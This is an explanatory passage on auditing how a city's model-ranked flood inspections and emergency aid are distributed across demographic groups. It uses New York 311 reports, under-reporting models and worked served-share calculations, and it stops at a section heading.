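# Comparing resource shares with population shares: how to audit inspections and emergency aid directed by a model

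## How does a model decide which areas are inspected?

Comparing resource shares with population shares is a way to audit how a public agency distributes a limited service. The auditor compares a group's percentage of the people in the places served with its percentage of the population. The group might be residents without a high-school degree, for example. A wide gap is a reason to look more closely at how the agency chose those places. Here, the services are inspections and emergency crews, and the agency bases its choice partly on a statistical model that estimates where problems such as floods have occurred, and so where crews and inspectors should go first.

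Agencies use models because they see few of these problems directly. City governments learn about fallen trees, flooded streets and rats largely from residents, and each notice of a problem from a resident is called a report. Many American cities take these reports through a non-emergency service on the telephone number 311. NYC311's *We're Your Bridge to City Government* advertises over 500 types of request, and *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) puts the number of requests New Yorkers made in 2021 at over three million.

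### From a flooded street to an inspection

Suppose a storm floods some of a city's streets, and the city has no complete list of which ones. Some of the residents who see flooding report it. The city then records, for each small district, whether anyone reported flooding.

The district is usually a census tract, a unit that the US Census Bureau draws up for population statistics. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, count 2,326 tracts in New York City, with a few thousand inhabitants each on average. Tracts are convenient because the Bureau publishes data on the income, race, education, home ownership and other characteristics of each tract's residents, so anyone can look up who lives in a given area. A tract that sent no reports is an unreported area, whether or not it flooded, and most of the city is unreported after a storm.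 About four hours after Hurricane Ida began in New York in September 2021, residents had reported street flooding in only 177 of the 2,221 tracts that Agostini and colleagues mapped.

A model takes the reports and any other data its designers supply, such as a map of which tracts border each other, census figures, or perhaps rainfall, and infers the probability that a flood occurred in each area. Agostini and colleagues set this probability to one for any area with a report, since they assume that nobody reports a flood that did not happen. For an area without a report, the probability falls between zero and one, and their model infers it mainly from whether neighbouring areas have reports.

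The assumption that every report is true is a simplification, and New York's sewer records give some idea of how large a one it can be. In the five fiscal years to 2025, according to the NYC Department of Environmental Protection's *State of the Sewers 2025* (2025), the city received an average of 11,775 complaints of sewer backups a year. Crews who opened the manholes confirmed about 2,638 of them. (A sewer backup is a different thing from a flooded street, and water can drain away before a crew arrives, so the unconfirmed complaints were not all mistaken.)

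Once the model has estimated each area's probability of flooding, the agency ranks the areas from highest to lowest and sends inspectors to the first *k*, where *k* is the number of areas it can inspect. This rule is called top-k allocation. If five areas have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 and the agency can inspect two, the area at 0.6 gets no visit, even though by the model's estimate it more likely flooded than not. Agostini and colleagues set *k* at 100 and ranked only the areas with no reports, reasoning that an agency could reserve some crews for them. The allocation was hypothetical, a calculation of where the rule would have sent inspectors after Ida.

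The list of inspections records which tracts were visited but not who lives at each site, so an auditor calculates the share that went to non-white residents from the census make-up of those tracts. For example, a visit to a tract with 4,000 residents, 60 percent of them non-white, counts as service to 2,400 non-white residents and 1,600 white ones, regardless of who lives on the flooded block. This is reasonable enough for a blocked drain on a shared street, but less so when the help reaches only one household. Likewise, a finding from tract data that white residents report more often is strictly a finding about tracts where more white people live, because the data don't record who made each report.

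### What reports leave out

An area's reporting rate is the probability that somebody reports a problem that occurs there. A city has under-reporting when some of its problems go unreported, and the under-reporting is unequal when reporting rates differ between groups.

A storm floods every area in two hypothetical districts, Hillside and Riverside, which have 100 areas each. The reporting rate is 80 percent in Hillside and 30 percent in Riverside, so the city receives reports from 80 areas in Hillside and 30 in Riverside. If it sends crews only to those areas, it misses 20 flooded areas in Hillside and 70 in Riverside, even though no official has favoured Hillside. Nothing in the records looks unusual, because the city would also have received 30 reports from Riverside if only 30 areas there had flooded and residents had reported every one.

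We cannot tell from reports alone which of these happened. Balachandar and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using inspections that New York schedules without waiting for a complaint. They compared 9.6 million reports from 2021 to 2023 with about a million ratings by city inspectors of such things as street surfaces, parks and rodent infestation. Among tracts in the same measured condition, those with higher incomes, more white residents, more university graduates and older residents reported problems at higher rates. This is good evidence that reporting is unequal, but it is less direct for floods, because the ratings covered five of the 139 types of complaint in the data and flooding was not among them. Balachandar and colleagues also cite Casey, Wilson and Yokum (2018), who found that residents' reports of rodents in Washington, D.C., were a poor guide to what inspectors then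 found.

A model fitted to flood reports predicts where people will report floods, which may not be where floods happen. Unless its designers build in a way to separate the chance of a flood from the chance that someone reports it, the model can't distinguish a street that rarely floods from one where residents rarely report flooding. If reporting rates differ between groups, the model can therefore treat those groups differently even without information about race or income.

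Suppose a model uses a simple rule that scores each unreported area by the fraction of its neighbours that reported a flood (Agostini and colleagues use this as one of their baselines). A second storm then floods all of Riverside again but only half of Hillside. A typical unreported area in Riverside scores 0.3, because all its neighbours flooded and 30 percent of them reported it. A typical unreported area in Hillside scores 0.4, because half its neighbours flooded and 80 percent of those reported it. The Hillside area ranks higher even though flooding around it was half as widespread. The rule doesn't use race or income, but the pattern of reports already reflects the difference between the two districts.

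More careful models can make a milder version of the same error. A homogeneous reporting model allows for missing reports but assumes one reporting rate for all areas, so it treats a lack of reports from Riverside the same as a lack of reports from Hillside. But a lack of reports is fairly strong evidence that a street stayed dry only if residents there report most floods. A heterogeneous reporting model lets the rate vary with an area's demographic make-up, and in the New York exercise Agostini and colleagues found that it produced an allocation closer to the make-up of the population. An agency that removes demographic data from its model to make it fairer may therefore be removing the model's only means of correcting for unequal reporting.

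### Agencies that rank

New York City's agencies have to disclose their algorithmic tools every year, and the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) covers 86 tools in use during 2025. The clearest case of inspection by model is the Fire Department's ALARM (A Learning Approach to Risk Modeling), which scores individual buildings. A machine-learning algorithm uses past incidents, housing characteristics and 311 data to estimate the probability that a structural fire will start in a building. The department combines this with a measure of how likely a fire there would be to injure or kill someone, and gives the building a score from one, the highest risk, to nine. Buildings with the same score are ordered by number of residents. The department uses the result to schedule inspections among some 330,000 buildings. The number of inspections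 can change from year to year. Fire companies carried out six percent fewer of these risk-based visits in fiscal 2025 than the year before, according to the City of New York.

ALARM predicts structural fires, which seldom go unnoticed, so unlike in the flood example, the outcome is presumably well recorded everywhere. Unequal reporting can then enter only through the 311 data among the model's inputs. How much it affects the predictions is an open question, and the department's disclosure doesn't break down inspected buildings by the race or income of their occupants.

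A newer tool uses less reliable records. Since October 2025, the city's Public Engagement Unit has used a Tenant Harassment Risk Model to pick buildings where its staff will knock on doors. The model scores residential buildings from 0 to 100 using violations, 311 complaints, the building's finances and eviction filings. Harassment has no equivalent of the dispatch log for fires, so a building whose tenants don't report it could look safer than it is.

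For flooding itself, New York sorts its catch basins (the storm drains under the street grates) into tiers instead of ranking areas by inferred probability. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 17* (2026), in force since July 1, 2026, requires the Department of Environmental Protection to inspect every basin on a schedule that reflects flood maps and the basin's own history, including past 311 complaints. Complaints therefore still have some influence on inspections, though the flood maps and the requirement to cover every basin should limit it. Since September 2025, the department has also had evidence that does not depend on residents, but only for places with a road camera. It comes from FloodVision, which, according to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation, detects flooding in footage from the city's road cameras and estimates the depth of the water.

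### Errors, allocation and benefit

An audit might examine the model's errors, the allocation based on its estimates, or the benefit to residents. People often confuse these, but a system can do well on one and badly on another.

An auditor measures a model's errors by comparing its estimates with what happened. Unreported areas usually have no record of what happened, so researchers often test whether the model predicts later reports. This test is useful, but if Riverside's residents rarely report floods, a model that predicts few reports from Riverside will score well while ranking Riverside too low. After Ida, two of the models that Agostini and colleagues compared predicted later reports about equally well but selected areas with different populations. How much an error matters also depends on the area. In the example of five areas and two inspections, underestimating the area at 0.7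 by a little more than a tenth means it isn't inspected, whereas the same error for the area at 0.2 doesn't change which areas are inspected.

How much residents benefit depends on what happens after the agency decides to send a crew, which may come late or find a problem it cannot fix. In *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, Liu and Garg (2024) tracked requests about street trees made to New York's parks department from 2019 to 2022. For the same category of problem, the wait between the first request and the inspection varied by borough. A substantial number of requests missed the city's published deadline, and some never led to an inspection. Waiting times are also incomplete because they are normally measured from the complaint. The city now resolves complaints about catch basins and street flooding within three days of a 311 request, according to *Mayor Mamdani Invests $108 Million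 to Improve Sewer Performance Citywide* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). That figure leaves out the time residents took to complain and any drains that nobody complained about. Liu and Garg note that a city could instead aim to equalise the time from when a problem occurs to when it is resolved, if it had estimates of how long people in different places take to report.

The allocation comes after the model's estimate and before the repair. It consists of the list of areas that the agency will serve and the people who live in them. Comparing resource shares with population shares audits that list. The allocation is the main subject here, and errors and benefits are covered where they affect how to interpret it. The auditor needs only the list and a census table, so the comparison can be ready the morning after a storm, before anyone knows which streets flooded.

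## How can a model estimate problems in areas that send no reports?

A model estimates problems in areas that send no reports by combining reports from elsewhere with an assumption about flooding or reporting. Without such an assumption, the model cannot distinguish a dry area from an unreported flood, as with Hillside and Riverside. Agostini and colleagues assume that neighbouring areas tend to flood together, so an area with no reports probably flooded if the areas around it sent reports. Their model then adjusts for how readily the area's residents report problems. This adjustment can change the order of the inspection list considerably, and its accuracy is limited by that of the estimated reporting rates.

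### Why reports alone are not enough

Statisticians call records like these positive-unlabelled data. Areas with a report are labelled positive and the rest have no label, so the unlabelled group includes both areas that flooded and areas that didn't. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, though a patient may also have diseases that nobody has diagnosed.

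The share of areas that report a flood equals the share that flooded multiplied by the reporting rate. In the first hours after Ida, 8 percent of New York's tracts sent a report. That could mean that 10 percent flooded and 80 percent of those reported it, or that 40 percent flooded and 20 percent of those did. The share that flooded is not statistically identifiable from the reports, because data from more tracts would make the 8 percent figure more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

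Knowing more about each area does not let a model separate how often problems occur from how often people report them. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) writes out the likelihood, the quantity maximised to fit a statistical model, for data in which some events were never recorded. The probability of an event and the probability of recording it appear only as a product, so an analyst can double one and halve the other, or even swap them, and the model will fit the data equally well.

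The simplest approach is to assume that every area has the same reporting rate. Bekker and Davis explain that the chance of a label (here, a report) is then proportional to the chance of the event, so ranking areas by either gives the same order. An agency that allocates resources to the top k areas needs only that order, so it wouldn't have to know the reporting rate. But the ranking can be wrong if reporting rates differ between groups, as they do in New York.

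If the reporting rate may vary, a model needs another way to distinguish a lack of flooding from a lack of reporting. One option is to assume that flooding and reporting depend on different characteristics. Weng and Engelhard simulated 4,000 patients with four characteristics. Two determined whether a patient had a condition, and the other two determined how soon a doctor would diagnose it. A method that used only the latter two to model how diagnoses were recorded did almost as well as a model trained on the patients' true conditions. The same method "completely fails" when it uses all four characteristics to model both the condition and the recording of diagnoses.

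Ecologists face this problem when they visit a site once and don't see the species they are looking for. According to *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods* (2015), single visits yield an estimate only of the probability that the species is present multiplied by the probability that it is detected if present. To separate the two, the characteristics that affect presence and those that affect detection must not overlap completely. This condition can be hard to meet for floods, because income, for example, may affect both whether residents call 311 and whether they live on low ground or above an old sewer.

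### Using the neighbours

Agostini and colleagues took their model from ecology, where Spezia, Friel and Gimona had used it in 2018 to map where species live. Each area has a hidden state, which is +1 if the area flooded and −1 if it stayed dry. The states follow an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the atoms next to it. If we knew the state of every other area, the probability that a given area flooded would be

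Pr(flooded | all other areas) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(θ₀ + θ₁S)))

where *S* is the number of neighbours that flooded minus the number that stayed dry. The parameter θ₀ sets how common flooding is across the whole city, and θ₁ sets how strongly neighbours resemble each other. Two tracts are neighbours if they share a border.

Suppose a tract has six neighbours, θ₀ is zero for simplicity, and θ₁ is 0.15, roughly the value that the model produced for Ida. The tract's probability of flooding is 0.86 if all six neighbours flooded, 0.65 if four did, and 0.14 if none did. Each neighbour that changes from dry to flooded multiplies the tract's odds of flooding by about 1.8.

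The second half of the model links floods to reports. Only a flooded area can send reports, and it sends at least one with a probability equal to its reporting rate. (Counting reports would have added little, because 96.5 percent of locations had one or none.) The homogeneous model uses one rate for the whole city, while the heterogeneous model makes the rate a logistic function of the area's demographic make-up:

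reporting rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₀ + α₁X₁ + … + α₆X₆)))

The six *X*s are the tract's population (on a logarithmic scale), median income, median age, and its percentages of white residents, university graduates and owner-occupied homes. Agostini and colleagues rescaled each so that zero is the average across tracts and one is one standard deviation above average. The logistic function turns any sum into a number between zero and one. If α₀ is zero, an average tract has a reporting rate of 0.5. If the coefficient on income is 0.5, an otherwise average tract with income one standard deviation above average has a rate of 0.62.

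Demographics appear only in this second formula, and the first uses only the map. This separation makes it possible to estimate both parts, but it also requires assuming that income, race and the other demographics have no direct connection with flooding.

Since nobody observes the true flood states, Agostini and colleagues estimate them together with the model's parameters by Gibbs sampling, a method that repeatedly redraws each unknown quantity while holding the others fixed. The algorithm starts from a random guess, then redraws each unreported area as flooded or dry, with a probability that depends on its neighbours' current states and its own lack of a report. Areas with a report stay flooded. The algorithm then gets new values for the demographic coefficients by comparing, among the areas currently marked as flooded, those that reported with those that didn't. It also redraws θ₀ and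 θ₁ to fit the current map of floods. Agostini and colleagues ran three separate chains of 60,000 rounds each and discarded the first 20,000. An area's inferred probability is essentially the fraction of the remaining rounds in which it flooded.

Redrawing θ₀ and θ₁ is the hard part because calculating the exact probability of a flood map requires a sum over every possible pattern of wet and dry tracts. With 2,221 tracts, the number of patterns has 669 digits. The algorithm avoids calculating this sum by simulating an extra flood map each time it tests new values, which makes the sum cancel out when it compares them with the current values.

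Reports from neighbouring tracts allow the model to estimate reporting rates. In most rounds, an unreported tract surrounded by many reports is classed as flooded, so it enters the comparison as a flooded tract that failed to report. If such tracts tend to have many renters, the estimated reporting rate falls for all tracts with many renters. Those that sent no reports then get a higher probability of flooding, even in parts of the city with few reports.

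This method does not work if floods do not cluster. Agostini and colleagues note that the model is again not identifiable when spatial correlation is zero, and their prior distribution for θ₁ is centred on 0.1 and rules out negative values. They are therefore partly assuming that floods cluster. That assumption is sensible for floods, because rain and sewers cross tract borders, but it would be much harder to defend for broken boilers.

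### How much a missing report lowers the probability

Suppose the neighbours' states suggest that an area flooded with probability *p*, before we take account of the fact that the area itself sent no report. Its reporting rate is *r*. Out of 100 such areas, 100*p* flooded, and 100*p*(1−*r*) of them flooded without reporting. Another 100(1−*p*) stayed dry and also sent nothing. The probability that an unreported area flooded is the first of these silent groups divided by the two together:

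Pr(flooded | no report) = p(1−r) / (1−pr)

Suppose two areas each have a flood probability *p* of 0.5 before the model accounts for the lack of reports. In an area with a reporting rate of 0.8, the lack of reports lowers the probability to 0.17. In an area with a rate of 0.2, it lowers the probability only to 0.44, because most floods there would go unreported. A homogeneous model that used a rate of 0.5 for both areas would estimate 0.33 for each, which is twice the correct figure for the first area and a quarter below it for the second.

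The calculation is easier with odds. The lack of a report multiplies the odds of flooding by 1−*r*, which is 0.2 in the first area and 0.8 in the second. The first area would therefore need prior odds four times as high for the two to have equal odds after no report. For example, if *p* is 0.5 in the second area, it would have to be 0.8 in the first.

Differences this large can change who gets an inspection. Suppose four areas have sent no report and the agency can inspect two.

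| Area | Probability before counting its silence | Actual reporting rate | Probability using the actual rate | Probability using a common rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Inspectors go to A and B under the common rate but to C and D under the actual rates, although the evidence from the neighbours was weaker there. A common rate cannot cause such a change by itself, because it lowers every probability but keeps the areas in the order given by *p*.

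In the full model, the effect also spreads between neighbouring areas, because *p* depends on an area's neighbours, which may also have no reports. A lack of reports from a neighbour with a low reporting rate is weak evidence of dry ground. In a district where few people report, each area's probability therefore stays higher partly because its neighbours' probabilities do. An error in the estimated reporting rate would spread in the same way.

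The same formula applies to patients. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) derives it for people with no recorded diagnosis, where *p* is the chance of disease and *r* is the chance that the record shows the disease. The researchers also tried the correction on data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It tested participants' blood when they enrolled, whether or not a doctor saw any need, so the researchers knew who had abnormal values. They used a model trained on recorded diagnoses to choose a fixed number of undiagnosed people for testing. They found more people with reduced kidney function and with anaemia when they adjusted the model's scores for unequal recording.

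This result is encouraging for the arithmetic, but Jeong and colleagues used blood tests to help estimate the recording rates, and a city has no equivalent measurement of every street. Guessing the rates could mislead a city. Among participants with blood values in the anaemic range, 57 percent of non-white participants already had a record of anaemia, compared with 36 percent of white participants. Assuming that the minority group was the under-recorded one would have led to a correction in the wrong direction.

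### When a difference in flooding looks like a difference in reporting

The parameter θ₀ is the same for every area, so the model gives a hilltop and a drained marsh the same baseline chance of flooding. If an area reports more floods than expected and data from neighbouring areas don't explain the excess, the model can account for it only by giving the area a higher reporting rate.

Agostini and colleagues found a case of this in their own results. When they fitted the model with one characteristic at a time, it estimated lower reporting rates in tracts with higher population density, even though more people living around a flooded street should make a report more likely. They attribute this to sparsely populated tracts tending to be large, which gives them more ground that might flood. Tract sizes in New York vary widely (the average is about 0.28 square kilometres, with a standard deviation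 of 0.40). The model's flood formula doesn't include land area, so the additional floods in large tracts appear in its estimates as a greater willingness to report them.

To check their results, they also divided the city into 1,238 grid cells of nearly equal area. The negative effect of density did not appear there, which is what we would expect if land area had caused it. The grid test is noisier, and most of its estimates for single characteristics were not statistically significant, so the missing effect would be weak evidence on its own. Combined with what we know of the model's structure, though, it makes the land-area explanation convincing.

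If the model overestimates the reporting rate of large tracts because they flood more often, it treats a missing report from one of them as strong evidence that the tract stayed dry. The tract then moves down the inspection list.

An estimate of how reporting differs between demographic groups could be wrong in the same way. Imagine two districts, Lowland and Upland, where residents report half of the flooded areas. A storm floods 60 percent of areas in Lowland and 30 percent in Upland, so the city receives reports from 30 percent of areas in Lowland and 15 percent in Upland. A model that assumes 45 percent of areas flooded in both districts will estimate a reporting rate of 67 percent in Lowland and 33 percent in Upland. It will then give an unreported area a 0.21 chance of having flooded in Lowland and a 0.35 chance in Upland. The true chances are 0.43 and 0.18, so the model directs inspectors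 to Upland when they should go to Lowland.

This example leaves out neighbouring areas, which would reduce the error. Lowland's many reports would raise the estimated probability of flooding in surrounding areas, and the model would then attribute part of the difference to flooding. The error should shrink most when a whole district is wetter, and least when the difference is between adjacent areas, as differences in land area often are.

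The groups that lose from such an error depend on who lives in each area. If Lowland is poorer than Upland, the model overestimates how much Lowland's residents report and sends them too few inspectors. If Lowland is richer and whiter, the model sends too many inspectors to Upland, and the served share of non-white residents rises because of the error. A comparison with population shares might count that as an improvement. Even the inspection ratings that Balachandar and colleagues used don't show how much of the difference in flood reports comes from unequal reporting.

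One fix is to let the baseline vary with land area, elevation or drainage. Agostini and colleagues leave this to future work and warn that changing the flood part of the model may make the model harder to identify. This risk should be smallest for physical characteristics that have little to do with whether residents call 311. Adding income or race to both the flood and reporting parts would recreate the overlap that made the method fail in Weng and Engelhard's simulation.

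*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) relies on an assumption about instruments rather than neighbours. It deals with databases of disaster losses, in which a county's recorded damage depends partly on how well the county collects data. The method needs a second measurement, such as a sensor reading, that responds to the true event but is unaffected by whatever distorts the records. It first estimates the underlying conditions from this second measurement alone, then attributes systematic departures in the recorded losses to reporting. Such a measurement may be hard to find for street floods, especially if a city has put its sensors where residents complained most.

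### A test on simulated floods

Agostini and colleagues had no record of which streets flooded, so they could not check the inferred probabilities directly. Instead, they ran a semi-synthetic test that combined New York's real map and census data with invented floods and reports. In each of 500 trials, they drew new values for the model's parameters, used them to simulate floods and reports, and gave the model only the reports, the city map and the demographic data. Because they had created the floods, they could compare the model's estimates with the right answers.

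The estimates were scored by AUC ("area under the curve"). Among areas without reports, this is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen flooded area above a randomly chosen dry one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Areas with reports are excluded because every model gets them right by definition.

When reporting rates varied with demographics, the heterogeneous model had an average AUC of 0.642, and the homogeneous model had 0.520. Scoring each area by the fraction of its neighbours that reported gave 0.513, and a Gaussian process, a standard method for smoothing data over a map, gave 0.501. So a model that ignores unequal reporting can do hardly better than chance at finding unreported floods, even though it allows for missing reports and uses the same map.

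But 0.642 is a modest score, since the better model still ranks the dry area first in about 36 of every 100 pairs. The test also strongly favoured this heterogeneous model, which had generated the data. Floods followed the Ising formula, every area had the same baseline, no report was false, and the six demographic characteristics fully explained the differences in reporting rates. Under those conditions, the model's score should be close to the best any method could achieve from the same information, because much of the flooding cannot be predicted from the reports and the map. On real floods, the score could be lower because these assumptions will not hold exactly, or higher if real floods cluster more tightly than the simulated ones.

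Agostini and colleagues also generated data with a single reporting rate for the whole city, which is what the homogeneous model assumes. That model scored 0.577, against 0.558 for the fraction of neighbours and 0.536 for the Gaussian process. They did not include the heterogeneous model, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy an agency would lose by allowing for differences in reporting where none exist.

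The model was much better at recovering the demographic pattern of reporting than at finding individual floods. Agostini and colleagues report that, across the trials, the correlation between true and estimated values was at least 0.91 for the demographic coefficients and above 0.60 for every parameter. This isn't surprising, because all 2,221 tracts contribute to each coefficient, while the estimate for one tract rests mainly on a few neighbours, most of which may have sent no report either. We can therefore have a good idea of which kinds of area under-report and still be quite unsure whether a particular area flooded.

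The simulated floods all obeyed the model's rules, so the test could not reveal the confusion over large tracts. Ecologists have tried a related method under harsher conditions. They normally separate presence from detection by visiting a site several times, but some now make up for missing visits by using the similarity between nearby sites and successive years. *Evaluating multi-season occupancy models with autocorrelation fitted to heterogeneous datasets* (Luza, Alard and Barraquand, 2025) tested this on 14,400 simulated data sets, most of them with 1,200 sites and ten years of surveys. The estimates stayed close to the truth when the number of visits varied widely between sites, or when latitude affected both presence and detection. Some overlap between the factors that affect presence and detection therefore need not ruin the estimates if there are several years of data and at least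 a few repeat visits.

Large gaps in the data caused larger errors. When Luza and colleagues confined all the surveys to a quarter of the sites, the model overestimated how often the species was present across most of the range, including in places with plenty of data. The comparison with floods is loose, because ecologists know which sites nobody visited, whereas a city cannot tell a district where nobody reports from one where nothing happened. Data from a single storm also include no second year and no repeat visits. Luza and colleagues cite earlier simulations by Doser and Stoudt (2024), in which second visits to only 10 percent of sites made the method much less dependent on having exactly the right model.

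## How is each group's share of the inspections calculated?

A group's share of the inspections is the number of its members living in the inspected areas, divided by the total number of residents there. The result depends on choices that are easy to overlook, such as how many areas to count and how to break ties.

An imaginary city with four unreported areas is small enough to check by hand.

| Area | Residents | Percentage in the disadvantaged group | Members of the group |
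|---|---|---|---|
| Dockside | 4,000 | 75% | 3,000 |
| Parkview | 2,000 | 25% | 500 |
| Millbrook | 3,000 | 60% | 1,800 |
| Kingsmead | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| All four | 10,000 | 54% | 5,400 |

The reference share is 54 percent if the auditor compares against everyone in the unreported areas, which is only one of the possible comparison populations. The model ranks Kingsmead first, followed by Dockside, Millbrook and Parkview, and the agency can inspect two areas. To find the served share, the auditor multiplies each served area's population by the group's fraction there, adds up the results, and divides by the total population of the served areas:

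served share = Σ(population × group fraction) / Σ(population)

= (1,000 × 0.10 + 4,000 × 0.75) / (1,000 + 4,000) = 3,100 / 5,000 = 62%

The share gap is 62 − 54, or 8 percentage points in the group's favour. Agostini and colleagues used the same weighted average for the 100 tracts in their New York exercise.

A plain average of the areas' percentages is 42.5 percent both for Kingsmead and Dockside and for all four areas, so the surplus disappears. This average gives Kingsmead's 1,000 residents as much weight as Dockside's 4,000. An auditor who averaged the served areas' percentages but took 54 percent from a citywide table would report that the group was under-represented by 11.5 points among the residents served. This mistake is easy to make because census tables list percentages tract by tract, while citywide figures are already weighted by population.

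### Ratio and coverage

Dividing the served share by the reference share gives a ratio, here 62/54, or 1.15. The ratio is more informative than the gap for small groups. A gap of −4 points is modest for a group that makes up 54 percent of the population, but it is four-fifths of the reference share for a group that makes up 5 percent.

Coady, Grosh and Hoddinott (2002) used this ratio in *Targeting Outcomes Redux* to compare antipoverty programmes in developing countries. If the poorest 40 percent of a population receive 60 percent of the benefits, the ratio is 1.5. The median of the 77 programmes they could score was 1.25, and 21 programmes scored below one, so the poor would have received a larger share of the benefits under random selection. Comparing programmes by this ratio requires care, because it cannot exceed one divided by the reference share. The maximum is 1.85 for the group in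 the four-area city and 2.5 for the poorest 40 percent of a country. The highest ratio they reported, 4.00 for a public works programme in Argentina, is possible only if the target group is no larger than a quarter of the population.

Some auditors prefer the logarithm of the ratio. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) used it in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* to check lists of job candidates at LinkedIn. A group with twice its desired share scores 0.69 and a group with half its desired share scores −0.69, whereas the plain ratios of 2 and 0.5 make the first departure look larger.

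Coverage is the fraction of a group that lives in served areas. In the four-area city, 3,100 of the group's 5,400 members live in Kingsmead or Dockside, so the group's coverage is 57.4 percent. Overall coverage is 50 percent, because the two areas hold half the residents. Dividing one by the other gives 1.15 again, which is no coincidence:

served share / reference share

= (members served / all served) / (all members / all residents)

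= (members served / all members) / (all served / all residents)

= group's coverage / overall coverage

The served population therefore matches the wider population if and only if every group has the same coverage. Ryzhov, Carlsson and Zhu (2025), in *Individual and group fairness in geographical partitioning*, impose this condition on the catchment areas of schools and other facilities, and note that it can be stated in terms of either matching populations or equal coverage. They can draw boundaries freely to meet the condition, but an agency that must serve whole areas often can't meet it. In the four-area city, no pair of areas has a served share of 54 percent, and the closest is Dockside with Parkview, at 58 percent.

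That pair also shows why an auditor should report coverage beside the ratio. Inspecting Dockside and Parkview gives the group a lower served share than inspecting Dockside and Kingsmead (58 percent against 62), but it reaches more members of the group (3,500 against 3,100). Parkview has more residents than Kingsmead, so the agency reaches more people, both in the group and outside it, with the same number of inspections. If the agency chose between these two pairs by served share alone, it would choose the one that reaches fewer members of the group.

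A Swedish programme of home visits to young children had a high ratio but low coverage on a national scale. Flores, Fäldt and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting equity in early childhood*, found that where the programme ran, it favoured needier areas more strongly than a proportional rule would have. But only 47 percent of high-need areas had access to it.

### The number of areas and the order of the list

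The served share can change abruptly as the agency works down its list.

| Areas served | Area added | Served share | Share gap (points) | Group's coverage | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kingsmead | 10% | −44 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | Dockside | 62% | +8 | 57% | 50% |
| 3 | Millbrook | 61% | +7 | 91% | 80% |
| 4 | Parkview | 54% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

With the same ranking, the agency seems to neglect the group badly if it can afford one inspection and to favour it if it can afford two. The gap always shrinks to zero once the agency serves every area. Because the gap depends on the number of inspections, *k*, Geyik and colleagues warn that their measure has to be computed for several values of *k*. A sensible auditor plots the served share against *k*, with the reference share as a horizontal line, over the whole range of inspections the agency could plausibly afford. Agostini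 and colleagues did this for up to 200 tracts, for race, poverty, education and home ownership. A gap that persists along the curve is more convincing than a gap at one point, but less so than it looks, because neighbouring points aren't independent, since the first 150 areas, for example, include all of the first 100.

Ties can matter as much as *k*. Suppose a cruder score ranks Kingsmead first and ties Dockside and Parkview for second. The served share is 62 percent if the software picks Dockside and 20 percent if it picks Parkview. Agostini and colleagues used the fraction of neighbours that reported a flood as a baseline. This score is prone to ties because most tracts have only a handful of neighbours, so only a few values are possible. Software often leaves tied rows in the order of the original file. Census tract codes begin with the state and county, and the Bronx has the lowest county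 code in New York City, so if the file is sorted by code, tied tracts in the Bronx would get the remaining inspections first. The auditor can avoid this by breaking ties at random many times and reporting the average share and its range.

### Boundaries and groups

A visit counts as service to everyone inside the area's boundary, so moving the boundary changes the served share even if the crew goes to the same drain. Suppose the Census Bureau had split Dockside into two tracts of 2,000 people each, with the group making up 95 percent of the northern tract and 55 percent of the southern one. The served share for Dockside and Kingsmead would rise from 62 percent to 67 percent if the drain were in the northern tract, and fall to 40 percent if it were in the southern one.

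Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. An appendix to *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) gives an example with 52 people, 28 of whom receive an unfavourable decision. The unfavourable rate is 90 percent in one small part of the map, but an analyst who uses only one set of boundaries can miss such a cluster. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, cite 2022 work by Xie and colleagues and by He and colleagues showing that people can also manipulate the boundaries to steer a model towards a desired fairness result.

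An auditor can check the result by repeating the audit on a second map. In a noisier test by Agostini and colleagues that used grid cells instead of census tracts, all six demographic coefficients kept the same sign. That supports the pattern of reporting rates, but the served share needs its own check because new boundaries also change which areas are neighbours, and therefore the ranking. If the two maps give different results, the one that matches how the agency dispatches its crews deserves more weight.

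The definition of the group raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the disadvantaged group in the four-area city consists of 3,200 native-born people and 2,200 immigrants, and that 2,800 of the native-born people and 300 of the immigrants live in Dockside and Kingsmead. The native-born people then have a served share of 56 percent and a reference share of 32 percent, while the immigrants have a served share of 6 percent and a reference share of 22 percent. The 8-point surplus for the disadvantaged group as a whole hides a 16-point shortfall for its immigrants.

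*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) proposes summarizing such cases by dividing the lowest group ratio by the highest. A value of one means that all groups have the same ratio. The four-area city scores 0.72 when residents are split into two groups, the disadvantaged and everyone else, but 0.16 when the disadvantaged are also split by birthplace.

Agostini and colleagues estimate that in New York the average reporting rate for white residents is 24 percent higher than for Black residents, 18 percent higher than for Hispanic residents and 12 percent higher than for Asian residents. A correction for under-reporting could therefore affect these groups quite differently, and a single non-white category would hide those differences. Narrow groups also have drawbacks, because census estimates for a small group in a single tract are imprecise and an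 auditor who checks twenty groups should expect a few large gaps by chance. It helps to name the groups before looking at the results.

### Visits of unequal size

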